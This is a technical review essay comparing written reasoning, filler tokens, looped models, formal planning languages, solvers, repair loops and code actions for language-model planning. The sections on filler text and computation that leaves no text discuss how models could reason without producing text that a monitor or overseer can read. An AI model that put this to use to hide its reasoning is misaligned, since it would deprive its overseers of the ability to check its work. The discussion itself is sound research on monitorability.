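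Their study included a control that resembles Chen and colleagues' experiments. A model that learns to write every intermediate arrangement receives far more information during training than one that learns only the final answer, so the researchers trained another model to predict the same arrangements without ever reading them back as input. This model scored higher than the one that learned only the answer, but it still couldn't solve the shuffling task well. To do that, the model had to write the steps down and use them. In the simulated robot tasks, the extra training labels accounted for nearly the entire gain. The results probably differ because picking up a bowl requires good perception but few steps that build on each other, while following a hundred shuffles requires a long sequence of such steps.

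The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, and it concerns inputs that grow without limit. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates how long a prompt must be before a related theorem guarantees that a real model fails without written steps. For the models in that study, the prompt would need more than 10^(10³⁴) tokens. The theorems therefore suggest why writing out steps helps, but only experiments can show how much it helps at ordinary lengths.

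Kurtulush ran such an experiment on three older models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On two sets of mathematics problems, written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. The largest model went from 40% to 94% on school-level word problems. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, the gain was between 0 and 4.6 points. Accuracy fell as problems required more steps in sequence when the models answered directly, but stayed roughly level when they wrote out their reasoning. On programming, written reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy by 23 points and lowered the smallest model's by 29. Kurtulush acknowledges that memorised answers may explain some of the high scores on the knowledge questions without reasoning.

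The theorem is less decisive for agents, because a list of actions is also written text that the model can refer back to. In the delivery example, a model that outputs only actions can find the truck's location from the last `drive` instead of recalculating the whole journey, so it can keep track of the situation without separate reasoning. But deciding what to do next can take many more steps, such as comparing routes or checking whether a move will block a later one, and a list of actions has no room for those steps. This fits Bohnet and colleagues' finding that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in its successful plans.

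### Filler text

If writing helps only because it adds computation, meaningless text should help too. Researchers test this by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer.

Filler tokens, such as dots, let a transformer do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Written reasoning can carry intermediate results back to the first layer, but filler can't, because the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out so far. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial amount of filler is still only as powerful as a circuit of fixed depth. If the transformer's numerical precision grows with the length of the input, the circuit can also count, but it doesn't get any deeper.

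This weakens one conclusion of the robot study. Chen and colleagues took the failure of blank tokens as evidence that computation isn't what makes reasoning useful. But blank tokens provide only parallel computation, while written reasoning also lets one step build on another. This difference hardly matters in simulation, where a model that wrote nothing did as well as one that wrote its full reasoning. On the real robot, the remaining advantage of written reasoning could come from its content or from the extra steps it allows, and the researchers didn't test blank tokens there.

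Early language models gained nothing from writing filler, such as dots, before an answer. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a model that wrote dots did no better than one that answered immediately, as their theory would predict for problems that need many steps in sequence. More recent models do gain a little. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, solved 45% of about 900 fairly easy competition math problems when it had to answer at once, and 51% when a count from 1 to 300 came before the answer. Dots, meaningless Latin and several repetitions of the problem worked about as well. It made almost no difference whether the prompt described the filler as space to think or as a distraction, which suggests that the prompt's wording does not explain the improvement.

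So some of the benefit of a longer text doesn't depend on its content, and a monitor couldn't tell from the filler how the model reached its answer. But the same model solved 91% of the problems with ordinary written reasoning, so filler accounted for only about 6 of the 46 points that reasoning added. The rest required text that carried intermediate results. Weaker models also tend to gain less from filler, which may be why it didn't help Chen and colleagues' simulated robot, whose model had only about a billion parameters.

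### Computation that leaves no text

A model can also gain sequential steps without writing anything, by passing its internal state through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Researchers call this latent reasoning and call models built for it *looped* models. Svete and colleagues prove that looping can do what filler can't, because each pass can build on the result of the last. As the number of passes grows with the length of the input, the model can match increasingly deep circuits. In principle, a looped model could therefore gain much of the power of written reasoning without producing any text for an overseer to read.

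However, looping doesn't automatically make the text disappear. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests of the Ouro models, which can run with different numbers of passes. On most of the eight tasks, adding passes made little difference to how much the models wrote. But the comparison stopped at eight passes, and nothing in it suggests that the models were under pressure to write less. A developer who wanted faster answers could train a looped model to leave out the text.

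Ordinary models are also getting better at solving problems without written steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports results from AISI's tests, which rated mathematics problems by how long they would take a strong competition student. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the best of the models tested earlier reached about 6 minutes.

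That is a large jump, and OpenAI's findings on unwritten reasoning suggest that the trend may continue as base models improve. It also means that the baseline for direct generation is changing. A 2024 comparison between a model that writes its reasoning and one that doesn't may greatly overstate how much writing it out would help a model released in late 2026.

The 40-minute figure doesn't carry over easily to agents, though. The times are estimates, and they describe how hard a problem is for a person, not how many sequential steps it requires. A student might spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an idea that leads to a short solution. A BlocksWorld plan with 800 actions needs no clever idea, but the model has to get hundreds of dependent decisions right. Both the theorem and Kurtulush's results suggest that writing helps most with this kind of work.

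## Which part of the pipeline raises the success rate

A pipeline that writes a formal description usually also gains a solver, a checker that returns error messages, extra attempts and more tokens. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, for instance, only the formalizer had retries. If such a pipeline scores higher, any of these extras could be the reason, and the readable structure may have contributed nothing.

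### A toy model of errors

Suppose a model gets each item right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance that all *n* items are right is then 0.99^*n*.

| Case | Reliability per item | Chance that everything is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions | 99% | 37% |
| 100 translated facts | 99% | 37% |
| 30 translated facts | 99% | 74% |
| 100 easier facts | 99.9% | 90% |
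| 100 facts, with a check that finds and repairs 80% of errors | 99.8% | 82% |

The first two rows show that translation has no advantage in itself. The formalizer is more accurate only if there are fewer facts than actions, if the facts are easier to get right, or if a check catches the errors. The same check would help a list of actions just as much.

A BlocksWorld problem with 30 blocks in one stack takes roughly 60 facts to describe the start and goal, and up to 120 actions to solve. If each fact or action has a 99% chance of being right, the formalizer has a 55% chance of making no errors and direct generation has a 30% chance. In the transport task that Jiang and colleagues used, 100 locations need 9,900 road facts, and a formalizer would have to get each one right 99.993% of the time to have even a 50% chance of getting them all right. The program that prints those facts is only four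 lines long, so it is much less likely to contain an error.

Real errors are correlated. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), two Claude models translated logic problems three times each. One translation was right 78.6% of the time, and at least one of three was right 81.3% of the time. If the attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard, the second figure would have been 99%. A model that misreads a sentence once tends to misread it again, so retries help less than the toy model predicts. But when the same number of errors falls on fewer tasks, more tasks come out entirely right.

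The toy check also never changes a correct item. If it wrongly changed more than about 0.8% of them, it would introduce more errors than it removed, even while fixing 80% of the existing errors.

### Training against repair

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, from June 2026, separates some of these components. Its formalizer, a specially trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gets up to five rounds of repair if the solver fails. On Logistics, this pipeline scored 78.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best model that generated actions directly. On Zenotravel, an air-travel task, it led by only 0.1 points.

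The paper's second experiment is more informative than this comparison of whole pipelines, because every file goes to the same solver.

| Files for which the solver found a plan, % | No extra training | Trained | Trained, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7 | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.4 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5 | 29.7 | 37.6 |

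With a formal description and a solver but no training, Llama's success rate was 9.7%. Training added 70 points, and repair added less than one. Repair made much difference only for GPT-OSS-20B, which training made worse. The English descriptions in this benchmark come from fixed templates applied to PDDL files, so the training largely taught the models to convert the English back into PDDL. None of the direct models received comparable training. Training the same Llama model to write plans directly for the same tasks would show how much of the lead comes from the formal description.

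The paper's measure of success is also a problem, because it is the share of grammatical files for which the solver finds a plan, even if the file describes the wrong task. A second measure, which compares the resulting plan with the plan for a reference file, gives similar figures, which is somewhat reassuring. But when every reference problem is solvable, the rate of agreement between plans should never be higher than the solver's success rate, and it is higher in most rows.

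### The same structure with and without a program

A more direct test keeps the written structure the same and changes only who or what works out the answer. Three studies have done this, none of them on planning.

| Score, % | Direct answer | Reasoning text | Structure, model decides | Structure, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 19.7 | 65.6 | 23.2 | 72.0 |
| Classifying texts by explicit rules | 75.2 | 74.1 | 70.1 | 79.8 |
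| Matching patients to clinical trials | 62.5 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 72.4 |

The first row comes from *PAL* (2022), which had Codex, an early code-writing model, turn word problems into Python. Codex solved 72.0% of the problems when an interpreter ran the code, but only 23.2% when it had to work out the code's result itself, hardly more than when it answered without writing out any steps. Current models trace code much better, so the gap between running the code and tracing it would probably be smaller today.

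The second row comes from *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), which tested 11 models on legal, scientific and medical texts. The score is F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Each model extracted the relevant facts, and then either the model or a rule-based reasoner applied the rules. Models that extracted the facts and applied the rules themselves scored lower than when they were shown a few worked examples instead. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that each extraction step gives the model another chance to make an error.

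The reasoner added about 20 points on clinical trial eligibility but less than one on hearsay, where the hard part is interpreting the text. When the models also had to state the opposite of each fact, the reasoner's average contribution fell from 9.7 points to 2.3.

The third row comes from *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) and is averaged over three models and three datasets. Formal structure without a solver did about as well as ordinary reasoning text, and adding the solver raised accuracy by seven points. But the solver made the system stricter. On the 2021 dataset, the system with the solver recognised 60% of eligible patients, while direct answers recognised 87%. About half the sample was ineligible, so rejecting more people raised accuracy.

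All three studies attribute more of the improvement to the program than to the structure. However, the program may be repeating work that the model has already done. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) followed up the earlier finding that formalizers often solve puzzles when they are supposed to be translating them. It examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models. In 85% of them, the model did some of the solver's work in its reasoning, and in 77% it reached a complete answer before writing the program. Most programs then searched for the answer again. When both answers were available, the output of these programs exactly matched the answer in the reasoning 88% of the time.

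The program was useful mainly when the model's own answer was wrong. In those cases, 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently gave a correct answer, compared with none of the 19 that printed the model's answer.

Amonkar and colleagues then replaced the problem's values with placeholders, and the program received the values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving from the models' reasoning without lowering accuracy. The models evidently didn't need to solve these problems to describe them, which is good evidence for the division of labour that advocates of formalizers propose. It doesn't show that this division works better than letting the model answer directly.

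### What a check can detect

Repair loops run a series of checks on a description and send any errors back to the model. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, use four programs in sequence, followed by a language model as critic. Applied to the delivery example, the programs would catch these errors:

| Check | What it compares | Error it detects |
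|---|---|---|
| Syntax checker | The file and PDDL's grammar | A missing bracket |
| Domain checker | The problem file and the domain file | `(road lyon)`, which names only one city |
| Solver | The starting facts and the goal | A missing `(road dijon lyon)`, which puts package 1 out of reach |
| Plan validator | The plan and the description | An action whose preconditions don't hold |

The invented road and the goal without package 2 pass all four checks because the programs don't receive the customer's request. A goal with only package 1 would be correct for a customer who had ordered only that package. Detecting such errors requires information from outside the file, which could come from the original request, the environment or a person who knows the task.

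*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization* describes an error like the missing road as a typical success for repair. The solver finds no plan, its messages point to what is missing, and the model adds one line. An extra road triggers no message, so Laule and colleagues use different tools for files with bad syntax, files with no solution, and files that have a solution but conflict with the task.

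Vaccarino and colleagues measured how much solver messages help on their own. Repairing only the descriptions that failed to run added nothing on logic problems or PDDL, because nearly all the wrong descriptions ran without errors. It added 10.7 points on constraint problems such as scheduling, where many descriptions failed to run.

The paper's own system, DRAGO, adds fixed rules that compare the description with the request, such as checking the number of objects mentioned in the text against the number declared in the file. It keeps a repair only if the checks find fewer errors afterwards. This raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 points across five benchmarks compared with a single translation, but the gain on PDDL was between 0.6 and 8.2 points, depending on the model. DRAGO can still miss a condition that the model left out. In the delivery example, it might detect a file that declares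 only one package, but not a file that declares both and omits one from the goal.

A simulator can also provide outside information. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) describes a loop that first fixes the errors a solver reports and then those that appear when the plan runs in a simulation. The simulation would expose the imaginary road. If package 2 were missing from the goal, however, every action would still work, and the simulator would report a problem only if it already had the correct goal.

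The critic in Rosa and colleagues' pipeline reads the original request, but it isn't reliable. The researchers inspected 24 of its decisions and agreed with 13. It had rejected 8 of 17 faithful descriptions and accepted 3 of 7 unfaithful ones. On three delivery and satellite domains, repair lowered the share of files that exactly matched the reference from 67% to 57%. A different file can describe the same task, but the drop still suggests that the feedback sometimes spoiled good files. More messages don't necessarily help either. *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (2025) reports that solver messages alone worked better than solver and validator messages together in Logistics, but not in BlocksWorld.

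### Outside verifiers and self-critique

Checks can also improve plans that a model writes directly. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that language models planned badly on their own but did better in everyday domains when an outside verifier pointed out their errors. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) generalized this into a design in which the model proposes plans and outside critics accept or reject them.

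In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested which part of that design helps. They gave GPT-4 four kinds of problem, including an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24, and let it try up to 15 times.

| Problems solved out of 100 | One answer | GPT-4 criticises itself | Verifier reports only right or wrong | Verifier names the first error | Same prompt repeated until the verifier accepts |
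|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| BlocksWorld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| BlocksWorld, disguised names | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks, partly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. The outside verifier raised the score on all four tasks, and repeating the original prompt preserved much of the gain. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes largely from making enough guesses and reliably recognising a correct one. That is a little too strong for BlocksWorld, where telling GPT-4 its first error solved 19 more problems than repeating the prompt.

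GPT-4 didn't write a formal description in any of these conditions, but the BlocksWorld verifier needed a correct PDDL description, which the researchers already had. So a correct formal description can be valuable even when the model plans directly.

Self-critique has since done much better. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's BlocksWorld score from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside verifier. With feedback from one, the score reached 91.5%. For self-critique, they gave the model the PDDL rules, told it to check each action's preconditions and then write out the resulting state, and took a majority vote over five critiques.

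In a related test with slightly larger problems, the full zero-example prompt raised accuracy from 56.1% to 79.5%. Without the detailed checking instructions, including the one to verify each action, accuracy rose only to 57.5%. The useful critique was therefore close to running a validator by hand. Written structure helped here without any outside program because it gave the model something definite to check against.

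This result doesn't carry over to checking translations. A procedure can check whether a plan follows the PDDL rules, but no comparable procedure can check whether the rules match the English. When models reviewed their own descriptions in Vaccarino and colleagues' study, they introduced errors into 11.8% of the correct ones, compared with 1.3% for DRAGO. On PDDL, self-review broke 254 descriptions and fixed 159, while DRAGO broke 12 and fixed 104.

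Outside feedback also has limits. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) reports that precise error messages sometimes help fix a nearly correct plan, but don't reliably do more than that.

### Checkable without being readable

The `drive` action from the delivery example could also look like this:

```
(:action q7
  :parameters (?a ?b)
  :precondition (and (z1 ?a) (z4 ?a ?b))
  :effect (and (not (z1 ?a)) (z1 ?b)))
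```

If a program replaces names consistently throughout both files, every plan for the original task corresponds to a plan for the renamed task with the same number of actions, though a solver might break ties differently. A final script can restore the original names before the truck moves. The accuracy that a solver adds therefore comes from the description being checkable and executable, not from whether a person could read it.

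Meaningful names can still help the model that writes the description. *PAL* replaced the variable names in its example programs with random characters, which made Codex less accurate even though the names don't affect how the interpreter runs a program. On two tasks, accuracy fell below that of ordinary chain of thought. Disguising the names in planning tasks also lowers the scores of many models that plan directly. A fair test of human readability would therefore rename the symbols after the model has finished writing the description.

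Readability helps when someone reads the description and corrects it. The customer in the delivery example might notice that the goal doesn't mention package 2, an error that all four programs would miss. People can use a robot's written reasoning in the same way. But *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that a human in the loop may not help if that person can't verify the answer. Someone who knows where the packages should go may still not recognize a missing precondition in PDDL.

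Errors in a readable representation can also go unnoticed if nobody checks it. Planetarium, a public benchmark, pairs English planning problems with reference PDDL files. Vaccarino and colleagues found that in half of its floor-tile test problems, 3,086 in all, the English didn't match the PDDL. Apparently nobody had reported these errors, although both versions were public. Rosa and colleagues also used floor-tile problems from Planetarium, so some of the mismatches they counted may come from errors in the benchmark.

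### An experiment that would separate the ingredients

*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests structured hints and repeated sampling, separately and together, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from coloured grids. The model solved 15.0% of the puzzles with neither, 17.5% with sampling alone, 20.5% with hints alone, and 24.4% with both. Hints therefore added 5.5 percentage points without repeated sampling and 6.9 with it.

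A planning experiment needs four factors: structure, solver, checking and token budget. Two settings of each would give 16 combinations, but a solver can't work from prose, which rules out four of them. The remaining 12 consist of three pipelines, each tested with and without checks and at two token limits:

- the model writes prose reasoning, then the actions;
- the model writes PDDL, then works out the actions itself;
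- the model writes PDDL, and a solver works out the actions.

The difference between the first two pipelines measures the effect of structure, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the solver. All three should start from the same English text and use the same model, with the same training or none.

In the conditions with checking, the same simulator would report the first impossible action in each plan, whichever pipeline produced it. It shouldn't report whether the plan met the goal, since that would give away part of the answer. The conditions without checking would need the same number of attempts, with the most common plan as the final answer. Otherwise, the benefit of extra attempts would be mistaken for a benefit of checking.

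Token limits should cover everything the model writes, including failed attempts. The amount of compute each method uses can change which one looks best. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) found that a solver pipeline could match or beat repeated sampling with less compute on narrow tasks with explicit constraints. But one small model wrote so few usable descriptions that it did worse with the pipeline than when it answered directly.

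If two pipelines had different outcomes on 30% of tasks, an experiment would need about 230 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in success rate at the usual 5% significance level. Testing all 12 combinations would then take about 2,800 runs per model, which most laboratories can afford.

Two additions would test readability. The first would use a program to replace every name in the finished PDDL with a random string. The solver's success rate should stay the same. Any drop in the second pipeline's rate would show how much the model relies on meaningful names. The second addition would give people who know the task five minutes to correct each description before planning begins, half of them with the original names and half with the random ones. The difference between the two groups' results would measure how much readability adds to accuracy.

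## How the choice of representation language changes the result

The experiment above uses only one formal language, PDDL. Another language could give a very different result with the same model and tasks. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, tested this on *asynchronous* tasks, whose steps take different amounts of time and can overlap, as when an oven heats up while the cook mixes the batter.

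Four models received the same tasks in English under three conditions. They either wrote the plan directly, wrote PDDL2.1 (a version of PDDL with durations) for a solver called OPTIC, or wrote a scheduling specification for CP-SAT, Google's solver for problems stated as constraints. They could rewrite a faulty PDDL2.1 or CP-SAT description up to three times. The prompt for direct plans forbade any explanation, though the models may have reasoned before answering. On most tests, a plan counted as correct only if it was valid and finished in the shortest possible time.

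| Success rate, %, average of four models | Direct | PDDL2.1 and OPTIC | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsyncPlan-XXL, 5 actions | 96 | 13 | 93 |
| AsyncPlan-XXL, 30 actions | 40 | 4 | 99 |
| AsyncPlan-XXL, 100 actions | 5 | 0 | 83 |
| AsyncPlan-XXL, all sizes | 39 | 5 | 94 |
| Robo Challenge (kitchen tasks) | 39.8 | 51.1 | 98.8 |
| Robo Challenge, task changes midway | 23.9 | 0.7 | 46.1 |
| Robotouille (detailed kitchen simulator) | 0 | 17.5 | 0 |

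The researchers built the 600 tasks in AsyncPlan-XXL from randomly generated networks of dependencies, then had Gemini 3 Flash, one of the four models they tested, give the steps realistic names and durations. Each dependency has its own sentence, unlike in "unraveling" problems, where a short sentence stands for thousands of facts. On tasks with 100 actions, three of the models scored 94% or more with CP-SAT, while GPT-5-mini scored 41%. Only Qwen3.6 still produced any correct plans directly at that size, scoring 20%.

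### One cake in two languages

One of the study's examples is a chocolate cake recipe with five steps: whisk the flour, cocoa and sugar (5 minutes), preheat the oven (15), sift the dry ingredients (3), grease the pans (2), and mix and bake (45). Sifting must come before whisking, whisking before baking, and preheating before greasing. The fastest schedule takes 3 + 5 + 45 = 53 minutes, with preheating and greasing done during the other steps.

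For CP-SAT, the model writes only a list of steps and dependencies. Slightly simplified, and with times in seconds, the list looks like this:

```
{"actions": [
   {"id": "step1", "duration": 300},
   {"id": "step2", "duration": 900},
   {"id": "step3", "duration": 180},
   {"id": "step4", "duration": 120},
   {"id": "step5", "duration": 2700}],
 "dependencies": [
   {"predecessor": "step3", "successor": "step1"},
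   {"predecessor": "step1", "successor": "step5"},
   {"predecessor": "step2", "successor": "step4"}]}
```

A conventional program turns each dependency into an inequality, such as *start of step 5* ≥ *start of step 1* + 300, and CP-SAT finds the start times with which the cake is done soonest.

PDDL2.1 has no direct way to say that one step comes before another. The formalizer has to invent facts that record which steps are waiting and which are done, and then make the actions change those facts. This is the baking step, with the starting facts and the goal:

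```
(:durative-action step5
  :parameters ()
  :duration (= ?duration 2700)
  :condition (and (at start (s5_pending)) (at start (s1_done)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (s5_pending))) (at end (s5_done))))

(:init (s1_pending) (s2_pending) (s3_pending) (s4_pending) (s5_pending))
(:goal (and (s1_done) (s2_done) (s3_done) (s4_done) (s5_done)))
```

The other four steps must be written the same way, and the file must also declare all ten facts. Each step therefore adds seven statements that the CP-SAT list doesn't need: two declarations, a starting fact, a goal, a condition and two effects. For 100 steps, that is 700 extra statements that have to agree with each other, in addition to the durations and the roughly 270 dependencies that both versions contain.

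### What went wrong in PDDL2.1

Zhang and colleagues compared each output on AsyncPlan-XXL with the network behind the task.

| Outputs that matched the task, % | Direct | PDDL2.1 | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 61.3 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Durations | 61.3 | 24.2 | 99.8 |
| Dependencies (recall) | 61.1 | 10.4 | 99.2 |
| Goals | 61.4 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Shortest total time | 40.8 | 45.0 | 98.3 |

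The PDDL2.1 files nearly always had the right number of actions, but the connections between them were often wrong. In one five-step task, GPT-5-mini correctly made step 1 wait for step 3, but also made step 3 wait for step 1, so neither could start. In the cake example, the same model made baking wait for the oven and the pans, which raised the total from 53 minutes to 62.

A cook would also wait for the oven, but the correct answer sometimes goes against common sense because the dependencies were random and the sensible names were added later. The prompts also differed. The CP-SAT prompt told the model not to add dependencies that the text doesn't state, while the PDDL2.1 prompt told it to ask what must be complete before each step can start and warned it about leaving something out.

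The figures for goals and dependencies probably make PDDL2.1 look worse than it was. The paper's example of an incomplete goal does require all five steps to be done, but under the name `step_done`, and the checker was apparently written to look for `s1_done`, `s2_done` and so on. On tasks with 10 actions, Gemini 3 Flash's PDDL2.1 files led to the correct shortest time in 96% of cases, yet none of the plans counted as correct. If the files had really lost many of their dependencies, those times would usually have been too short. Total time is therefore a fairer comparison. On that measure PDDL2.1 scored 45% and CP-SAT 98%, which is still a very large gap, though smaller than the one between 5% and 94%.

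Most of that gap comes from having the model write PDDL2.1 directly. In a further experiment, the model instead wrote a neutral list of actions, durations and dependencies, and a fixed program translated the list into either language. With PDDL2.1, accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%, although the text of the paper's appendix gives lower figures for the same test. With CP-SAT, it rose from 83.4% to 92.8%. When the list was perfect, CP-SAT reached 100% but PDDL2.1 reached only 83.9%, because of failures in the translation program and in reading OPTIC's plans.

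The comparison is more about how much of the encoding the model has to write than about the two formal languages. The CP-SAT specification is little more than the neutral list, and the model never writes a constraint. Hua and colleagues' form-filling system also gained from dividing the work this way.

### What went wrong in direct generation

On AsyncPlan-XXL, the direct and CP-SAT conditions asked for almost the same list of every duration and dependency, but the direct condition also asked for the shortest total time. At 100 actions, 77% of the direct answers were missing or unreadable, compared with 0.5% of the CP-SAT lists. Most of the fall from 96% to 5% therefore comes from answers the scoring program couldn't use, not from bad schedules. The models may have run out of space while working out the total, and they had no chance to rewrite a faulty answer.

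These tasks also don't need a solver. Since any number of steps can run at once, a step can finish at

*finish time* = *its own duration* + *the latest finish time among the steps it depends on*

and a short program can apply this rule to each step in turn. The result is good evidence for leaving the arithmetic to a program, but it says little about search.

Robo Challenge is a better test of search because its 140 tasks include limits such as a fryer that holds one item. One plan that Gemini 3 Flash generated directly had a potato start frying at 3 seconds, although a fish occupied the fryer until 8 seconds. On tasks where the cook must choose which orders to fill before a deadline, the success rate was 3.8% with direct generation, 0% with PDDL2.1 and 100% with CP-SAT.

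The models' CP-SAT specifications failed completely on Robotouille, an older set of ten kitchen tasks. Its simulator tracks where the robot is, what it is holding and how often it has stirred or cut something. The CP-SAT schedules and the direct plans often failed at the first or second action, for example because the robot wasn't at the right table. PDDL2.1 succeeded in 7 of 40 attempts. Zhang and colleagues treat these failures as bookkeeping errors and removed robot movement from Robo Challenge. That is reasonable if the aim is to study scheduling, but it also removed the kind of detail that PDDL is designed to describe and that a list of durations and dependencies can't represent.

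### When the task changes midway

In the changing version of Robo Challenge, new orders or deadlines arrive while the kitchen is working. The new plan has to keep every finished or running action and reschedule the rest. With PDDL2.1, two-thirds of the attempts failed because the new files were invalid or had no solution. With CP-SAT, nearly half failed because the specification had the wrong format or contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-5-mini correctly made mashing the potato depend on boiling it, but left boiling out of the list of actions because the potato was already on the stove, so the checker rejected the specification.

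Zhang and colleagues then asked the model to write only what the new event had changed. A program kept the finished and running actions fixed, and CP-SAT rescheduled the remainder. Average success rose from 46.1% to 84.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from the models that had struggled to rewrite the whole specification. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 3.6% to 83.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash rose only from 83.6% to 85.7%.

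The repair condition also had an easier translation task because its prompt described the event in JSON, a standard text format made of labelled fields, and this may account for part of the gain. Direct generation had no equivalent repair mode, so the 84.5% shouldn't be compared with its 23.9%.

### Worlds the agent can't fully see

A standard solver treats any fact missing from a PDDL file as false, even when the agent doesn't know whether it's true. If the truck driver in the delivery example doesn't know which city package 1 is in, the file can't list its location, and the solver will report that no plan exists.

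The system in *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* avoids this problem by using temporary goals. The formalizer describes only what the agent has observed and sets a goal the agent can reach, such as entering an unexplored room. The solver finds a plan for that goal, the agent carries it out, and the formalizer adds the new observations to the file. With o3-mini, this method succeeded in 86% of trials in a game about finding a coin in up to 11 rooms, compared with 52% when the model chose each action directly. In the household game ALFWorld, the rates were 38% and 5%. The formalizer had a higher success rate in six of eight combinations of model and game.

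If an action failed, the system undid the plan's earlier actions and let the formalizer try again from the same point, an advantage a real robot wouldn't have. It also depended on error messages that explain what went wrong, such as a door being closed.

Some of the remaining failures came from having the model rewrite the file after every observation. It sometimes dropped a room the agent had already visited, and the agent then rediscovered it. One possible remedy, suggested by the repair method for changing tasks, is to have the model write only the new facts and a program add them to a permanent record.

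*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared cautious agents, which planned using only facts they had observed, with bold agents, which guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. It tested both direct generation and formalizers with three models. Success rates were similar. The cautious agents usually had fewer failed attempts but needed more calls to the model. When the bold agents received accurate statistics about room layouts, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious ones.

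The statistics were statements such as "83% of the time, room_3 is to the west of room_8". Ordinary PDDL can't express that probability, because a fact is either in the file or not. The bold formalizers mostly wrote the likely connections as facts, so the solver couldn't distinguish guesses from observations or prefer a safer route. If a plan relies on three such connections and they are independent, the chance that all three exist is 0.83³, or 57%. Huang and colleagues didn't test inaccurate statistics, which would presumably cause more failures. Prose can express that a connection is only probable, although a model may not plan accordingly.

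### Python as the language of action

Most agents act through *tool calls*. The model writes a short JSON message that names a tool and its inputs, receives the result, and writes the next message. To find out which of 40 packages haven't reached Paris, an agent needs 40 messages like this one:

```
{"tool": "locate", "package": "p1"}
```

An agent that writes Python can do it in one step:

```
print([p for p in packages if locate(p) != "paris"])
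```

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared actions written as executable code, an approach it calls CodeAct, with JSON and plain-text actions in 17 models. On 82 tasks that mostly needed several tools, code had the best or joint-best success rate for 12 of the models. The often-quoted 20-point gain comes from the strongest model, a version of GPT-4, which solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With code, it also needed about two fewer turns per task, which matters because each attempt was limited to ten turns. Most of the open models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in any format.

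A recent robotics study gives a similar result with a much stronger model. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra controlling simulated robots on 700 task instances, with the same basic movements available as tool calls or as Python functions. The model succeeded in 71.7% of instances with code and 63.1% with tool calls. On the tasks that both solved, code used about half as many model calls and 65% fewer input tokens.

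Again, the limit on model calls explains part of the difference. There were 96 tasks that only code solved and 36 that only tool calls solved. In 52 of the 96, the tool-calling agent had used up its allowed calls (40 on most tasks). Excluding those 52 tasks, code's lead shrinks to 44 against 36. In these tests, code seems to help mainly by getting more done per call rather than by improving the agent's decisions.

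*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by giving both formats a single turn. Code matched or beat JSON in 11 of 14 models, but its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 77.0% against 78.6%. Three GPT models wrote the characters `\n` where their scripts needed an actual line break, so the scripts crashed. Without those three models, code averages 82.3% and JSON 78.0%. A working agent would see the error message and could try again, but the models in this test could not. The dummy tools only repeated their inputs, so the test measures whether a model can write the right calls, not whether it can use the results.

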